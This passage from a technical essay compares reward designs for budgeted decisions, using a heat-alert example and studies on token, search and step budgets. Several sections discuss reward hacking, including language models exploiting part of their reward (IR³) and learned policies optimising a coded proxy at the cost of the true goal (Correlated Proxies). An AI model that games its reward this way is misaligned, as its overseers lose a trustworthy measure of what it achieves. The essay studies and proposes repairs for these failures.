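Here U is the policy's average use, B is the budget and η is a small step size. For each unit the policy uses, λ is subtracted from its reward. λ rises when use exceeds the budget and falls when use is below it, but never goes below zero. In the five-day example, with η = 0.1 and λ starting at 0.5, the hot-day policy uses an average of 0.99 of its three alerts. λ reaches zero after three updates and stays there, as the theory of slack constraints requires.

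A minimum-spend constraint uses the same method in reverse and brings the fault back. If the designer requires at least three alerts, the program adds a bonus μ for each alert and raises it whenever the policy issues fewer. Starting from zero, the hot-day policy's shortfall of 2.007 alerts raises μ by about 0.2 per update. After five updates μ is 1.0035, just above the harm of a needless alert. The best policy then issues all three alerts, the shortfall disappears, and μ stops rising at nearly the smallest penalty that causes waste.

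When a contract actually imposes a minimum, as with the utility that promises nine event days, this constraint belongs in training. The final bonus then measures how much reward is lost by making the last required intervention, and a designer could use that figure to argue for a lower minimum.

Another option is to limit waste instead of total use. *IR³* (2026) proposes splitting a language model's reward into a clean part and a part the model exploits, then capping the second. A multiplier rises when exploitation exceeds the cap and falls when it is under control. For alerts, the cap might apply to those issued on mild days, if the designer can identify them.

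*IR³* also describes two simpler repairs, which are to ignore the exploited part or to subtract it. In the five-day example, that part is the subsidy of L per alert. Ignoring it restores the true objective, while subtracting it penalizes each alert by L, so even hot-day alerts are no longer worthwhile if L is above 3.

### How a replacement can overcorrect

Rewarding a policy for each unit of budget it saves reverses the sign of the unused-budget penalty. In the five-day example, a bonus of k points per unused alert leaves the hot-day policy best as long as k is below 3. Above 3, the best policy never alerts. The safe range is this wide only because the example has two kinds of day. If some warm-day alerts were worth 0.8 points, a bonus of 1 would stop the policy from issuing them.

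Li and Shi tested the extreme case of penalising an agent for bad actions without rewarding it for results. Success fell to zero in every training run, because doing nothing is the easiest way to avoid penalties. Success did not collapse when the agent also earned rewards for results and credits for good actions. On a set of command-line tasks, destructive commands fell from 3.7 to 0.7 per episode, while productive ones rose from about 4 to 13. Task success was low either way, at about 12 per cent without the penalty and 10 per cent with it.

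A reward for results does not always prevent the collapse. When Yang and colleagues added a penalty for every token, accuracy fell to zero and the model produced short, useless answers, even when a fully correct response earned 5 points and using every available token lost only 1. With those values, using every token would be worthwhile if the model solved more than a fifth of the problems. The collapse may therefore have been a failure of training, in which the model learned the certain benefit of shorter answers more easily than the uncertain benefit of correct ones.

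Learned prices can also overcorrect. In the stock-control task, Mguni and colleagues trained a standard algorithm, PPO, with the hard cap alone and with a learned price added. Adding the price cut the share of demand met from 98.6 to 61.5 per cent, although the five runs varied widely. This is possibly because the price responded to every order the policy proposed, including those the cap would have blocked anyway. On the diabetes task, the same algorithm kept glucose in range only about 12 per cent of the time even without the price, so the price cannot explain that failure.

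#### Pay for savings only when the task succeeds

The simplest way to keep a policy from quitting is to reward savings only when the result is right. L1-Max does this for tokens, and *One Policy, Any Budget* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) does it for web-style searches. The latter's savings reward multiplies the share of the search budget left by a score that compares the answer with other correct answers to the same question. The score is 1 for the answer that used the fewest searches and about 0 for the one that used the most.

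For example, if a correct answer uses two of five searches and other correct answers used between one and four, it earns 0.6 × 0.67 = 0.4. A wrong answer earns nothing for leaving searches unused. Sun and colleagues then multiply the result by the success rate across attempts at that question, so the pressure to search less nearly disappears on hard questions.

They tested this weighting with a 4-billion-parameter model on questions that require several facts.

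| Weight on savings | Accuracy | Correct answers per search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8% | 0.226 |
| Full weight on every question | 35.4% | 0.328 |
| Half weight on every question | 36.6% | 0.334 |
| Weight falls on hard questions | 37.5% | 0.342 |

Rewarding unused budget did not reduce accuracy in this test, and may have increased it slightly. The incentive to save helped most when it was weakest on hard questions, where the policy is most likely to give up. This is a single test with one model, and the differences in accuracy are small.

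#### Harsh penalties near the limit

*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* compares ways of discouraging overspending in agents that operate simulated apps or move around a grid. The budget limits tokens, steps or calls to other programs, depending on the experiment. The shortfall in the table is how far each reward fell, on average, below the best one tested at the same budget, in percentage points of tasks solved within budget.

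| Treatment of overspending in training | Shortfall |
|---|---|
| Learned price for overspending, plus a charge for the amount | 2.9 |
| Only success within budget earns anything | 3.3 |
| Charge on all spending from the first unit | 3.8 |
| Any overspending scores −1 | 6.0 |
| Learned price for overspending alone | 7.5 |
| Episode stops at the limit | 7.6 |

The score of −1 improved compliance but reduced the number of successes, because it can make an agent stop when it might still have finished. Suppose success scores 1, stopping scores 0, and an agent near its limit has a 40 per cent chance of finishing in time and will otherwise overspend. If overspending scores 0, the expected score for continuing is 0.4, so the agent continues. If overspending scores −1, the expected score is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the agent stops and loses the four in ten such cases that it would have completed. Xia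 and colleagues' reasoning controller stopped too early under an overspending penalty for a similar reason.

In the last row, stopping episodes at the limit did worse than letting them continue for no reward, which complicates the advice to use a hard cap. This is probably because the agent learns from what happens after the limit. A designer can let an agent exceed the budget in a simulator and enforce the cap only in real use. MINT's cap instead removes actions that would exceed the budget and lets the episode continue.

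None of these rewards penalises unused budget, yet the trained agents generally used more budget on harder tasks and when given larger step or token budgets. The comparison used one random seed per setting, so gaps of less than about a point mean little.

### Repairs for a fault the designer cannot name

All these replacements assume that the designer knows the penalty is to blame. Two more general methods do not require that.

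#### Stay close to a trusted policy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) assumes that designers choose a reward because it matches their goal under familiar behaviour. Formally, the coded and true rewards correlate over the situations encountered and actions taken under a base policy, such as current practice. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the coded reward gives a worse true return than the base policy.

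The five-day example fits this definition. If the base is the hot-day policy and the penalty is coded as a subsidy of 2 per alert, each alert it issues earns 3 points under the true reward and 5 under the coded one, and every other step earns zero under both. The two rewards are perfectly correlated, yet optimising the coded reward lowers the true return from 2.98 to 0.97. The correlation does not cover mild-day alerts because the base policy never issues any.

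Laidlaw and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the base policy. They measure the distance with the χ² divergence:

χ² = Σ μ(s, a)² / μ_base(s, a) − 1

Here μ(s, a) is the share of time the policy spends taking action a in situation s, and μ_base is the same share for the base policy. Raising an action's share from 1 to 10 per cent adds 0.99 to the sum, while raising another's from 10 to 19 per cent adds only 0.26. The distance is infinite if the policy takes an action that the base policy never takes. In the example, this would rule out alerts on mild days, although in practice a trained network only estimates the distance.

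The method prevented reward hacking better than the usual method in all four areas tested: traffic control, pandemic policy, glucose control and language-model training. The usual method compares only the probabilities of actions and ignores which situations the policy reaches.

The result depends on the base policy. The learned policy would stay close to inaction if the base hardly ever issued alerts, and it would keep using up its alerts every September if the base did. The Weather Service's record would be the obvious base for heat alerts, but it contains no example of leaving alerts unused, because each budget in the heat-alert study equals the number of alerts the Service issued.

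#### Correct the reward from people's preferences

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* keeps the designer's reward and learns a correction g to add to it. The method trains a policy on the current reward, then shows people pairs of episodes, one from that policy and one from a reference policy. It adjusts g to match their preferences, retrains the policy and repeats.

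Two further terms keep the correction small. One discourages changes where the original reward already matched people's preferences. The other applies where it didn't, and favours lowering the worse episode's score over raising the better one's.

For example, in a five-day period with no hot days, the penalised policy might issue three alerts and score −3, while the hot-day policy issues none and scores −6. A health official prefers the hot-day policy. The method converts a difference in scores into a predicted probability of preference, 1 / (1 + e^(−difference)), so the uncorrected reward gives the official's choice a probability of 5 per cent. A correction of −2 for each mild-day alert lowers the penalised policy's score to −9 and raises that probability to 95 per cent.

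After this correction, alerts on hot days still receive the old subsidy. The corrected reward therefore works like a penalty for every hot day without an alert, with the same mild tendency to save too much of the budget.

On a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, the method matched or beat the alternatives, including learning a whole reward from preferences, and it needed far fewer comparisons. The experiments used preferences generated by a formula, so they don't show how well the method works when people's preferences are inconsistent. The method also needs a reference policy that sometimes leaves budget unused. A designer who already suspects that the penalty is the problem can retrain without it, which takes much less work.

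### When the reward needs no replacement term

Some designers add the penalty for reporting purposes. An agency that has to justify unused alerts could instead publish the share of hot days on which it issued an alert. In the five-day example, the hot-day policy and the penalised policy cover the same 99 per cent of hot days, but the first uses 33 per cent of its alerts and the second uses all of them. Sun and colleagues' measure, correct results per unit used, also distinguishes the two, since it would be 1 for the hot-day policy and 0.33 for the penalised one.

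The designer can compare a policy fairly with a benchmark that uses its full budget without adding a penalty to the reward. One way is to test both under several caps and report how much of the budget each used alongside its results. If the question is only which policy picks better days, the designer can require both to issue the same number of alerts during the test.

| Why the designer wanted the penalty | Replacement | Evidence | Main weakness |
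|---|---|---|---|
| The learner stopped acting | Payment per use with a refund, or a credit for verified progress | Proof that the refund leaves the best policy unchanged; faster theorem proving with credits (Li and Shi) | The refund does not help methods that score whole episodes; credits need reachable progress |
| The policy missed worthwhile uses | Charge for each missed opportunity | Five-day calculation; no direct test | Needs a sound measure of need; a policy can escape by emptying its budget |
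| The policy waited too long, then spent everything | Separate decision about whether to act | Diabetes simulation (Mguni and colleagues) | One virtual patient |
| Leftovers have a real cost or later value | Price them at that amount, or carry them over | Five-day calculation; shared token budgets (Yang and colleagues) | The right price changes with the number left; long episodes need more data |
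| An overspending penalty made the policy quit | Reward only success within budget, with a hard cap in use | Comparison of ten budget rewards (*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*) | Stopping training episodes at the limit can cost successes |
| A contract sets a minimum | Constraint at that minimum and no higher | Five-day calculation | Still forces needless use up to the minimum |
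| Unused budget looks bad, or comparisons seem unfair | Report need met and results at several caps | Five-day calculation | Officials may still judge by the total spent |
| The cause of the bad behaviour is unclear | Stay close to a trusted policy, or correct the reward from preferences | Four simulated settings (Laidlaw and colleagues); benchmarks with generated preferences (*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*) | Both depend on a reference policy that does not itself waste the budget |
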